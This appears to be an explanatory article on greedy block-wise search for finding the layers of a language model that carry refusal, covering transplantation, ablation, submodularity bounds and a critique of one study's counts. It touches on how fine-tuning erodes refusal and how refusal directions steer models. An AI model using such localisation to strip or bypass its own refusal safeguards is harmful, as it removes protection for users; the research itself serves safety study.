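# Greedy block-wise search for safety-relevant layers: method, pitfalls and comparison with gradient-based localisation

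## What it means to locate a behaviour in a model's layers

Greedy block-wise search is a procedure for finding which parts of a language model carry a particular behaviour. Researchers use it mostly to study safety behaviour, especially refusal, where a chat model declines harmful requests because its developers trained it to. The procedure adds or removes one group of layers at a time and, at each step, keeps the choice that changes the behaviour most. Its results are easy to misread without knowing what a layer is, how a model comes to refuse, and the different things researchers mean by "locating" a behaviour.

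### Layers, sub-modules and blocks

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Most such models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design and different weights. For every token in the prompt the model holds a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Each layer adds something to this vector and passes the sum on to the next layer. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write one step of it as

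$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two sub-modules. The attention sub-module brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, through several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP sub-module (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) transforms each position separately. The fuller equation that Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, give shows that the MLP takes its input after attention has already added its output, so the order inside a layer matters. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

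Depth is simply a layer's place in the stack. Papers usually count from zero, so a 28-layer model has layers 0 to 27.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, switching off one layer does not cut the path from the layers below it to the layers above it. But every later layer computes from the altered sum, so a change at layer 8 may take effect only through layer 20. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, therefore measure a layer's fresh output and the accumulated stream separately, and they get different results from the two.

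The meaning of "block" varies between papers. Bosco and Srinivasan, like many others, use "transformer block" for a single layer. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), who ran a greedy search for refusal in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, use "block" for the MLP weights of four consecutive layers, so their Block 3 contains only the MLP weights of layers 8 to 11. Other studies use different units. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists single weights, neurons (a row or column of a weight matrix), runs of whole layers, and the small matrices that LoRA adds to fine-tune a model efficiently. From here on, a *layer* is one transformer unit with its attention and MLP sub-modules, a *sub-module* is a part of a layer, and a *block* is whatever unit a search adds or removes, usually several consecutive layers or only their MLP weights.

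### Refusal, over-refusal, and the two models

Pre-training on large amounts of text gives a model its language and general knowledge. Whether it declines harmful requests depends largely on later training. Developers fine-tune it on example answers or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human preferences between answers guide the training. Both methods change the model's weights, so researchers can compare an *aligned model*, which has had safety training, with a *base model* of the same architecture that has not.

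"Base" is relative to the aligned model, so a base model may already be fine-tuned. One of the two base models that Zong and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a fine-tuned reasoning model. Its aligned partner, RealSafe-R1-7B, had further safety training on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 direct harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get around refusal). For the other pair, Zong and colleagues describe the aligned model as a fine-tune of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B and give the base simply as Llama-3.1-8B. If that means the pre-trained release, the two models' weights also differ because of ordinary instruction tuning, and a transplant would carry over some of those changes along with the refusal behaviour.

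A refusal count depends on how refusal is defined. Zong and colleagues inspected all answers by hand and counted a refusal only when the model explicitly rejected a request because of its harmful or unethical implications. They treated an evasive answer with no useful harmful information as safe, but not as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues search each answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is faster but can miss a refusal in unusual words. The count also depends on the format of the prompt. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template with special tokens. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that follow the instruction, the share of harmful instructions refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The weights had not changed, so two refusal counts are comparable only if the template is the same.

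*Over-refusal* is declining a harmless prompt. It typically happens when the prompt contains a word that often occurs in harmful ones, such as "kill" in "How to kill the process", a question about computers that Li, Yao and colleagues give as an example. Any search for safety-relevant layers has to test harmless prompts alongside harmful ones, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. If a researcher copies a block into a base model and the model then refuses many more prompts, the block may have transferred an ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, or only a general tendency to decline. The researcher can't determine which by testing harmful prompts alone.

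### Four questions under one name

Papers on "localisation" of refusal address at least four questions, about sufficiency, necessity, detection and intervention. A layer can matter a great deal for one and very little for another.

*Sufficiency* is about which weights are enough to produce the behaviour. Zong and colleagues test it by copying chosen weights from the aligned model into the base model and counting how many harmful prompts the hybrid refuses. When Li, Yao and colleagues copied layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the pre-trained Llama-3-8B, the answers became more coherent and detailed, but the hybrid still showed no tendency to refuse.

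A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour cannot occur without it. Researchers usually test this by ablation, switching the component off in the aligned model and checking whether the model refuses less.

These measure different things, and their results differ when a model contains a redundant layer. In a hypothetical model, layers 9 and 20 each add one unit of the same refusal signal to the residual stream whenever a prompt is harmful, and one unit is enough to make the model refuse. In the base version, neither layer adds any signal. On 100 harmful prompts, the experiments would give the following results.

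| Model | Harmful prompts declined |
|---|---|
| Aligned, unchanged | 100 |
| Base, unchanged | 0 |
| Base with aligned layer 9 | 100 |
| Base with aligned layer 20 | 100 |
| Aligned with layer 9 switched off | 100 |
| Aligned with layer 20 switched off | 100 |
| Aligned with both switched off | 0 |

Suppose either of two layers is enough to make a model refuse. Copying either layer into the base model produces refusal, but ablating either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who ran only the ablation test would conclude that refusal is located elsewhere. A greedy search starting from the base model would select one of the two layers, then rank the other with the irrelevant layers because adding it changes nothing, even though the two do the same job. If the model instead needed both layers to refuse, copying one would have no effect and ablating one would abolish refusal, so each layer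 would be necessary but not sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two patterns as OR and AND gates. Activation patching overwrites a model's internal state with the state from another run, and they stress that evidence of sufficiency does not imply necessity, or the reverse. This sort of redundancy occurs in real models, where researchers have found "backup" attention heads that take over part of a task when another head is disabled. The takeover seems to be incomplete, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves 30% for an ablation to detect. A post on the Alignment Forum, *how to think about activation patching*, adds that any one of the heads can be nearly sufficient alone only if the effect of the redundant signal saturates quickly, as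 it does in the invented model.

Sufficiency also depends on what surrounds the chosen components. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) calls a set of attention heads sufficient if the model keeps its performance when researchers ablate all the others. In a transplant, the rest of the base model still handles grammar and interprets the request, which makes the test easier to pass. But the surrounding weights lack the changes made by safety training, so a block that is important in its own model could fail in the base model. For a strong claim about a circuit, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, requires several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

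*Detection* concerns where in the stack the model's activations first differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Li, Yao and colleagues placed every prompt inside the same template, so that the vector at the final position starts out identical for all of them and any later difference must come from the layers. They then drew 500 random pairs of prompts and measured the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) of each pair's vectors at every layer. In the first few layers, similarity was about the same for pairs of two harmless prompts as for pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. A gap between the two kinds of pair opened in the middle of the stack, widened and then levelled off. The pre-trained versions of three of the four models had no noticeable gap, so Li, Yao and colleagues attribute it to safety training. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models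 via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and finds the same gap in aligned models.

However, the depth at which the difference appears depends on how it is measured. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), simple classifiers already separate the prompts in early layers. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a classifier can detect one small, consistent difference among thousands of numbers, whereas the average angle between two vectors changes little until the difference is large.

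Distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones is also different from refusing them. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state at the last token of the instruction mainly reflects whether the instruction is harmful, while the state at the last token of the whole template mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless prompt, the prompt's hidden state grouped with those of harmless prompts at the earlier position and with those of refused prompts at the later one. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harm. So a layer from which harmfulness can be easily decoded may have little effect on whether the model refuses.

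*Intervention* is about where a change to the model works best. In the best-known test of whether localisation can identify that place, it barely helped. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to estimate which layers hold each fact, then edited the fact at various layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The finding may not carry over from facts to refusals, but it removed a common justification for localisation studies.

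Evidence closer to refusal is mixed. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a refusal direction, a vector that makes a model refuse when added to its activations. A direction estimated from a layer's fresh output controlled refusal, while one estimated from the accumulated stream led to degenerate text. Where they applied the direction made no detectable difference. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, finds that the best layer for steering differs from the layer where a classifier reads the signal best, and is usually earlier. Its proposed explanation is that steering needs both information that is already present and enough remaining layers to amplify the change.

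By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.945 between how well refusal can be read at a layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and how strongly steering there affects compliance. This result comes from one small model, 80 prompts and eight steered layers. Both quantities also rise with depth, which alone would make them correlate. In layers 0 to 2, the refusal direction classified 65% to 88% of the prompts correctly, but steering had no effect or a negative one.

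### Why researchers look for such layers

One reason to locate refusal in a model's layers is to explain why small fine-tuning updates can weaken it, even when the training data is harmless. Zong and colleagues suggest that this would happen if refusal were concentrated in a few weights, because an update that happened to change those weights would do disproportionate damage. They add that transplantation shows where safety-relevant information is stored, but not how the model computes with it.

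A more practical aim is to protect a model's safety during fine-tuning. Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on harmless data in which every answer opened with a compliant phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful questions the models answered by an average of 58.03 percentage points, compared with 2.84 points when the researchers froze the layers they had identified as safety layers. The choice of layers mattered. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share was 6.15% with layers 6 to 12 frozen, 65.77% with layers 0 to 5 frozen, and 33.65% with layers 13 to 31 frozen. The protection was much weaker when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. With 200 of these added to 1,000 normal ones, Llama-2-chat answered 68.3% of the harmful questions with its safety layers frozen and 93.5% without freezing.

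In the same experiments, freezing a scattered set of "security-critical" neurons identified by an earlier study gave almost no protection. Li, Su and colleagues note that published findings conflict on whether freezing works at all. When they tried to replicate the safety-layer method, they confirmed its first stage, the gap in cosine similarity, but could not reproduce the over-refusal test that sets the exact boundaries.

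The remaining aim is targeted repair. If fine-tuning has damaged refusal, a developer might restore only the few weights responsible. Li, Su and colleagues describe earlier work in which patching damaged safety weights restored refusal while maintaining accuracy on the new task. But a model must process the meaning of a request before it can decline it, so some of the weights used for refusal are also used for ordinary tasks. Repairing only a few layers can still change how the model answers harmless questions.

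## How greedy block search works and when theory supports it

Finding the blocks that carry refusal is a subset-selection problem. A model with $n$ blocks has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of blocks, and modifying each set produces a different model. The researcher wants the set of a given size that has the largest effect on refusal. Greedy search builds this set one block at a time and never revisits a choice. It therefore takes little compute, but whether it finds a good set depends on how the blocks interact.

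### Forward and backward search

The search needs a list of blocks and a score $f(S)$, which assigns a number to every set of blocks $S$. In a transplantation study, $f(S)$ is usually the refusal count of the hybrid that takes the blocks in $S$ from the aligned model and everything else from the base model. Greedy forward selection then has four steps:

1. Start from the empty set, which is the unchanged base model.
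2. For each block outside the current set, build the hybrid that has this block in addition to the current set, run it on the test prompts and record its score.
3. Keep the block whose hybrid scored highest. If several tie, apply a tie-breaking rule.
4. Return to step 2. Stop when the set reaches a chosen size, when no remaining block raises the score, or when no blocks remain.

When candidates tie on refusals, Zong and colleagues choose the one with more answers that are safe without being explicit refusals. They run the search until every block is in the set. In one run, refusals fell from 12 to 11 at the fifth block but ended at 21, so a search that stopped at the first drop would have missed nine of them.

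The search outputs the order in which it added the blocks and, for each size $k$, the set of the first $k$ blocks with its score. Zong and colleagues describe this set as the best-performing subset at each size, but it is only the best one the search found. Each greedy set contains all the smaller ones, but the best possible sets need not be nested in this way. For example, if the best pair is blocks 2 and 5 and the best trio is blocks 3, 4 and 6, one greedy run cannot return both.

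Backward elimination starts from the full set of blocks. At each step it tests the removal of every remaining block and drops the one whose removal lowers the score least, stopping when the next removal would take the score below a floor the researcher has set. Work on circuits often uses a faster version, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents it as an algorithm. This version goes through the components once in a fixed order, for example from the output back to the input, and deletes each one if the rest still reproduces the model's behaviour closely enough. It takes one test per component, but a different order can give a different result. A stricter version repeats the pass until no single component can be deleted, which takes on the order of $n^2$ tests for $n$ components.

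### Counting the evaluations

The first step of a forward search tests $n$ candidates, the next tests $n-1$, and so on down to one. A full run therefore takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations, each of which runs a modified model on the whole prompt set.

| Units searched | Full greedy run | All non-empty subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 blocks | 28 | 127 |
| 8 blocks | 36 | 255 |
| 28 single layers | 406 | 268,435,455 |

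Exhaustive search is feasible over seven or eight coarse blocks but not over single layers. On a benchmark of 30 prompts, a greedy run over seven blocks produces 840 answers and an exhaustive search produces 3,810. The extra answers add considerable work if people read every one, as Zong and colleagues did, but much less if a classifier labels them.

Some questions need only part of the exhaustive search. There are seven ways to choose six blocks out of seven, so a researcher can find the best six-block hybrid with seven evaluations, a quarter as many as the greedy run requires. Testing every pair takes 21 evaluations. Zong and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of the four layers in Block 3, and on one benchmark a greedy search using those results would have missed the best set of three layers.

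### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

The standard guarantee requires two properties of the score. A score is *monotone* if adding a block never lowers it. It is *submodular* if it has diminishing returns: for any set $A$ inside a larger set $B$, and any block $v$ outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{v\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{v\}) - f(B).$$

If block 5 adds four refusals to a hybrid that contains block 3, it can add at most four to a hybrid that contains blocks 3 and 6.

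Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if $f$ is monotone and submodular and the empty set scores zero, a greedy set of $K$ blocks reaches at least the fraction

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{K}$$

of the best score that any $K$ blocks can reach. The fraction is 75% for two blocks and 70% for three, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, as $K$ grows. The condition on the empty set is easy to meet. Zong and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the base model had answered, so the search starts from roughly zero refusals.

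A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the best three blocks together give 30 refusals. Under diminishing returns, their separate gains must sum to at least 30, so at least one of them adds 10 or more alone, and greedy search picks a block at least that good. The shortfall is now at most 20. Adding the same three blocks would still close it, so by the same reasoning the second and third picks each remove at least a third of the remaining shortfall. The final shortfall is at most 8.9, so the greedy set achieves at least 70% of the best score.

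The argument fails if blocks achieve more together than the sum of their separate gains. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced a number, the submodularity ratio $\gamma$, for how far this can go:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,T} \frac{\sum_{b \in T} \left[ f(L \cup \{b\}) - f(L) \right]}{f(L \cup T) - f(L)}$$

Here $L$ is any subset of the greedy set, including the empty set, and $T$ is any group of up to $K$ other blocks. The numerator sums what the blocks in $T$ contribute individually, and the denominator is what they contribute together. For a submodular score, $\gamma$ is 1. In general, each greedy step closes at least $\gamma/K$ of the shortfall instead of $1/K$, and the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$. This is 63% for $\gamma = 1$, 39% for $\gamma = 0.5$, 10% for $\gamma = 0.1$, and 0% for $\gamma = 0$.

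Das and Kempe proved this bound for linear regression, where the score is the share of variance that a set of variables explains. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) extends it to any monotone, non-negative score. The paper also tightens the bound using the curvature $\alpha$, which measures how much a block's gain can shrink as other blocks join it. Curvature runs from 0 to 1, and the guarantee becomes $\frac{1}{\alpha}(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma})$. This equals Das and Kempe's bound when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches $\gamma$ as $\alpha$ goes to 0.

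These results are hard to apply to refusal. In regression, the correlations between the variables give a lower limit for $\gamma$, but there is no such shortcut for a refusal count. Calculating $\gamma$ from its definition requires scoring every set of $K$ blocks, which would already reveal the best set.

A more basic problem for localisation is that all these bounds concern the greedy set's score, not which elements it contains. In the worst case that Bian and colleagues construct, the greedy set and the best set have no element in common. This may not matter to someone who only wants a hybrid that refuses, but someone trying to locate refusal could get a set with a respectable score and none of the right blocks. The risk shrinks when the set is large compared with the number of blocks, because any two sets of six blocks out of seven share at least five. *New Performance Guarantees for the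 Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) uses this kind of overlap to prove stronger bounds for sets that contain at least half of all elements.

Monotonicity can also fail. Refusal fell at some point in five of the six main runs by Zong and colleagues. Suppose six blocks each add five refusals independently, while a seventh gives six refusals alone and cancels the effect of all the others. This score still has diminishing returns. Greedy search picks the seventh block first and stays at six refusals, although the other six blocks together would give 30. As the number of five-refusal blocks grows, the greedy score becomes an arbitrarily small fraction of the best score. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends greedy guarantees to scores that can fall, with bounds that depend on a version of curvature, but it still assumes the score is submodular.

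A published run allows a partial check of these assumptions. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses greedy search to rank regions of an image, shows that under a monotone submodular score the gains of successive picks can never increase. The block picked at step 3 would have added at least as much at step 2, when the search chose another block whose gain was at least as large. One of the refusal runs by Zong and colleagues begins with gains of 7, 4 and 5, which contradicts submodularity if the counts are exact. With 30 prompts and randomly sampled answers, a difference of one refusal could also be chance. A run that passes the check is only weak evidence of submodularity, because it covers only the few sets of blocks that the search visited.

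It might seem safer to combine sufficiency and necessity in one score. Some image studies do this, and credit a set of regions both for what it restores when present and for what its removal destroys:

$$F(S) = G(S) + G(V) - G(V \setminus S)$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions and $G$ is the model's response. Gu and colleagues prove that $F$ can be submodular only if every region has a fixed contribution, regardless of the others. $F(S)$ and $F(V \setminus S)$ always sum to the same total, so diminishing returns for one set imply increasing returns for its complement. A score that added the refusals gained by copying some blocks to the refusals lost by leaving them out of a full transplant would have the same form and the same problem.

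Greedy search can still do well when the conditions fail. Bian and colleagues found that it matched a much slower standard method on an experimental design problem whose score is not submodular. But for refusal, any claim that it works has to rest on evidence rather than on the theorem.

### Blocks that need each other and blocks that replace each other

The failures are easiest to see with three blocks. In the invented counts below, block C always adds five refusals. Blocks A and B are either *complements*, which have an effect only together, or *substitutes*, each of which has the full effect alone.

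| Aligned blocks in the hybrid | Refusals if A and B are complements | Refusals if A and B are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 |
| A and C | 5 | 25 |
| B and C | 5 | 25 |
| A, B and C | 25 | 25 |

When A and B are complements, a forward search for two blocks wrongly picks C first, because A and B each score zero alone. Neither of them then adds anything to C, so the search ends with five refusals, while the best pair, A and B, gives 20. The separate gains of A and B sum to zero and their joint gain is 20, so $\gamma = 0$ and there is no theoretical guarantee. Backward elimination does better here. Removing C from the full set loses five refusals and removing A or B loses 20, so the search drops C and keeps A and B.

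Single ablations underestimate the importance of blocks that can substitute for each other, as with layers 9 and 20 in the earlier example. Ranking blocks by the damage from removing each one alone would put C first and give A and B no importance. A stepwise backward search avoids this mistake because it retests the remaining blocks after each removal. Once A is gone, removing B reduces refusals by 20, so the search removes C next, leaving B.

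A single mechanism could make two layers either substitutes or complements. Layers 9 and 20 were substitutes because one unit of the refusal signal was enough for every prompt. They would be complements for a prompt that needed two units. A benchmark would probably contain both kinds of prompt, so the total count would mix the two patterns.

A backward search can keep unnecessary components even if it retests after each removal. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components whose outputs are $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs by exclusive-or, so the repeated terms cancel in pairs and the result is $x_2$. The first component alone would give the same result. But a search that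 starts from the full network and deletes one component at a time can remove only the one that outputs 0. Deleting any other component either leaves a repeated term uncancelled or loses $x_2$ itself. The search therefore stops with five components, each of which looks essential when tested alone, although four of them could be removed in matching pairs.

Hadad and colleagues call a set *locally minimal* if removing any one component breaks it, and *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components breaks it. Removing components one at a time guarantees only local minimality. The two coincide under monotonicity, which means that adding components to a working set never stops it working. A transplant is not monotone if some aligned blocks counteract others.

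Shortcuts that speed up a forward search can make it even more likely to miss blocks that work only in combination. Gu and colleagues score all candidates once, discard those whose gain is far below the highest, and retest only the most promising. When they explained classifications by the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 with 50 regions per image, this cut the average number of evaluations from 1,736 to 872. Their measure of how quickly the chosen regions restore the classification fell only from 0.824 to 0.799. But such a filter discards a block early if it has no effect until its partner is selected.

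### Why the order is not a ranking

Each position in a greedy order records a block's gain given the blocks already chosen, so the order does not necessarily rank blocks from most to least important. If blocks A and B are substitutes, the tie-breaking rule puts one of them first and the other comes last, behind C.

The gains are no more reliable as a measure of importance. If A and B are complements and the search runs to the end, it adds C for a gain of five refusals, then A for none, then B for 20. Those 20 refusals depend equally on A and B, but the whole gain is attributed to B because it was added after A. In a real run, a large jump from a block added late may have the same cause.

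The notes *Optimization of submodular functions* point out that the tie-breaking rule has no effect on the theoretical bound, but it can still determine which blocks a paper reports. Refusal counts out of 30 are small whole numbers, so ties are common. In one of the six searches by Zong and colleagues, no single block produced any refusals, so the number of other safe answers determined the first pick.

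The first pick in a greedy search is the only one that does not depend on earlier choices. The search starts with the block that has the largest effect when copied alone, which is also what a single-block test measures. Agreement between the two methods on the first block therefore adds no new evidence.

### Alternatives to a single greedy run

For seven or eight blocks, exhaustive search is the most direct remedy. It gives the true best set of every size and shows which blocks are complements and which are substitutes. For any two blocks $i$ and $j$ and any set $S$ of other blocks, the quantity

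$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

is positive if they achieve more together than apart, negative if they overlap, and zero if they act independently. With $S$ empty it is $+20$ for A and B as complements and $-20$ for A and B as substitutes. A score is submodular exactly when this quantity is never positive.

For finer units, a researcher can try every set of $q$ elements as a starting point and complete each one greedily. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) analyse this method in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*. For a set of six under a monotone submodular score, the guarantee rises from 67% of the best possible score with plain greedy search to 73% with $q = 1$ and 79% with $q = 2$. Each increase of one in $q$ multiplies the order of the number of score evaluations by $n$, and no algorithm that uses the same order of evaluations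 can guarantee more. Starting from every pair also ensures that the search tests any two complementary blocks together, even when the guarantee does not apply, though it could still miss three blocks that work only in combination.

*Beam search* keeps several partial sets at each step instead of one. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use it to choose which parts of a model to prune so that it gives fewer unsafe answers. They start with the five components most strongly associated with unsafe answers and prune a tenth of the weights in each, which gives five versions of the model. In each later round, they extend each version in up to five ways, test the resulting 25 or fewer on safe and unsafe text, and keep five. Their "greedy" alternative prunes the component with the highest importance score at each step without testing every candidate, so it needs less computation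 but is cruder than the greedy search described above.

Forward selection over 28 layers with a beam of five would take at most 1,918 evaluations, compared with 406 for plain greedy search. In the three-block example, a beam of two would keep C and either A or B after the first step, and would find the complementary pair at the second. But if several other blocks had small individual effects, they would fill the beam and exclude both A and B.

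Adding *swap steps* is a correction that takes less compute. After choosing $K$ blocks, the search tries exchanging each one for each unchosen block and accepts any exchange that raises the score. One pass takes $K(n-K)$ evaluations, or 75 for three layers out of 28. In the example with complements, greedy search picks C and then, by tie-break, A or B, and exchanging C for the missing partner raises the score from 5 to 20. But if a fourth block, D, also added five refusals independently, greedy search would choose C and D, with a score of 10. Exchanging either for A or B would lower the score to 5, so the search would accept no swap and miss the better pair, A and B.

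*Shapley values* address the problem of ranking instead of the choice of a set. The idea comes from game theory. A block's Shapley value is its average gain over all the orders in which the blocks could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ f(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

where $\pi$ is an order and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of blocks that come before $i$ in it. The values sum to the difference in score between the full set and the empty one, and two blocks with identical effects always get the same value. So A and B no longer depend on a tie-break. When they are complements, each is the one that completes the pair in half of all orders, and each gets 10. C gets 5.

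The values are also 10, 10 and 5 when A and B are substitutes, because each of the two comes before the other in half of the orders and adds the full 20 refusals there. Copying the two blocks with the highest values would therefore give the best pair if A and B are complements, but if they are substitutes it would give only 20 refusals, when A and C would give 25. Gu and colleagues raise the related objection that Shapley methods can dilute the importance of correlated regions.

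Exact Shapley values need the score of every subset, so for seven blocks they require no further evaluations once an exhaustive search is complete. For 28 layers, a researcher has to estimate them by sampling random orders, and each order takes 28 evaluations. The number of evaluations in one greedy run would cover 14 orders, which is a small sample if a layer's gain varies widely with its position in the order.

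## Copying blocks from an aligned model into its base model

The main evidence on whether greedy search can locate refusal comes from the transplantation experiments of Zong and colleagues. They conclude that MLP weights account for most of the refusal behaviour, that layers 8 to 11 matter most, and that copying more aligned blocks can make a hybrid model refuse less. Their counts strongly support the claim about MLP weights. The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is much weaker, and the reported drops in refusal are small enough to be due to chance.

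### Models, prompts and scoring

The study uses two pairs of models. In the *Qwen pair*, the aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B and the base is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers, which gives seven four-layer MLP blocks. In the *Llama pair*, the aligned model is saferlhf_ultra_sft and the base is Llama-3.1-8B. Both have 32 layers, which gives eight blocks.

The harmful prompts come from three benchmarks. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest match each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one, while AdvBench contains only harmful instructions. For each model pair and benchmark, Zong and colleagues kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the base model answered. They filtered the harmless prompts in the same way, keeping those that the aligned model wrongly refused. Thirty harmless TwinPrompt prompts passed this filter for the Qwen pair, but only five for the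 Llama pair.

They also built a larger set for the Qwen pair by combining a list of paired actions with randomly drawn opening phrases. They applied the same filter and kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. If several of these prompts share an action, the set contains less independent information than its size suggests.

The filter keeps only prompts on which the two models differ, so the counts measure how much of the gap between them a hybrid closes. A hybrid that refuses 19 of 30 harmful prompts has closed 63% of that gap, but 63% is not its refusal rate on harmful prompts in general. Similarly, the over-refusal count measures how much of the aligned model's over-refusal transferred with the copied weights.

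The aligned model in the Qwen pair is prone to over-refusal. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained it, report its results in *RealSafe-R1* on XSTest, a benchmark with unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. The 7B model fully refused 98.0% of the unsafe prompts and 88.8% of the safe ones, compared with 35.5% and 8.4% for its base. Their 32B model refused only 18.8% of the safe prompts. Copying blocks from the 7B model could therefore raise refusal counts mainly by making the hybrid decline anything that looks sensitive.

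As noted earlier, the Llama base may lack instruction tuning as well as safety training, so a transplant may carry over more than refusal. A summary by the model-hosting company Featherless, *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), also describes the aligned model as a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the filter suggests that the base was the pre-trained release. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 79.3% of 876 harmful prompts, more than half of them from AdvBench, so an instruction-tuned base would have answered far fewer of the candidates. This evidence doesn't prove which weights Zong and colleagues loaded.

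### How often a hybrid refuses by chance

Zong and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Larsen measured this by drawing five answers to each harmful prompt at temperature 0.7 and using a language model to label them. The label changed at least once for 17.2% of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 20.1% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and a few came from the labelling model.

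Because of this randomness and the filter, the unchanged base model would probably not score zero if tested again. Suppose a base model never refuses 80 of 100 prompts and refuses each of the other 20 half the time. After one run, the filter keeps the 80 and about ten of the 20. On a second run, the model refuses about five of these 90 prompts.

Two features of the Qwen pair make such a baseline likely. The base model already refused about a third of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it probably has many borderline cases. The maximum answer length also rose from 1,200 tokens during filtering to 2,000 for the hybrids. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a response cut off at 1,200 tokens might have ended in a refusal if it had continued.

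Zong and colleagues report no second run of the base model on the filtered prompts, but their results suggest that it might have refused about 8% of them. On the 100-prompt set, four hybrids with very different aligned weights each refused exactly eight prompts: one with all the attention weights, and others with the first five layers, five middle layers or the last five layers. On SGXSTest, the same four kinds of hybrid refused two or three prompts out of 30. If a baseline refusal rate explains these counts, the weaker transplants may have transferred no refusal at all. The Llama pair shows little sign of a baseline, since most of its small transplants produced no refusals.

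Zong and colleagues tested three greedy orders for the Qwen pair on 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. All three orders end with the same hybrid, which has every aligned MLP block, so they unintentionally tested that hybrid three times. It refused 3 prompts in two of the tests and 6 in the other. Most of the differences between competing blocks in the study are no larger than this gap of three refusals.

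### MLP weights compared with attention weights

Before searching over blocks, Zong and colleagues copied whole classes of weights. In the table below, the rows for groups of layers include both attention and MLP weights.

| Aligned weights copied | Qwen, TwinPrompt (30) | Qwen, SGXSTest (30) | Qwen, AdvBench (30) | Qwen, larger set (100) | Llama, TwinPrompt (30) | Llama, SGXSTest (30) | Llama, AdvBench (30) |
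|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
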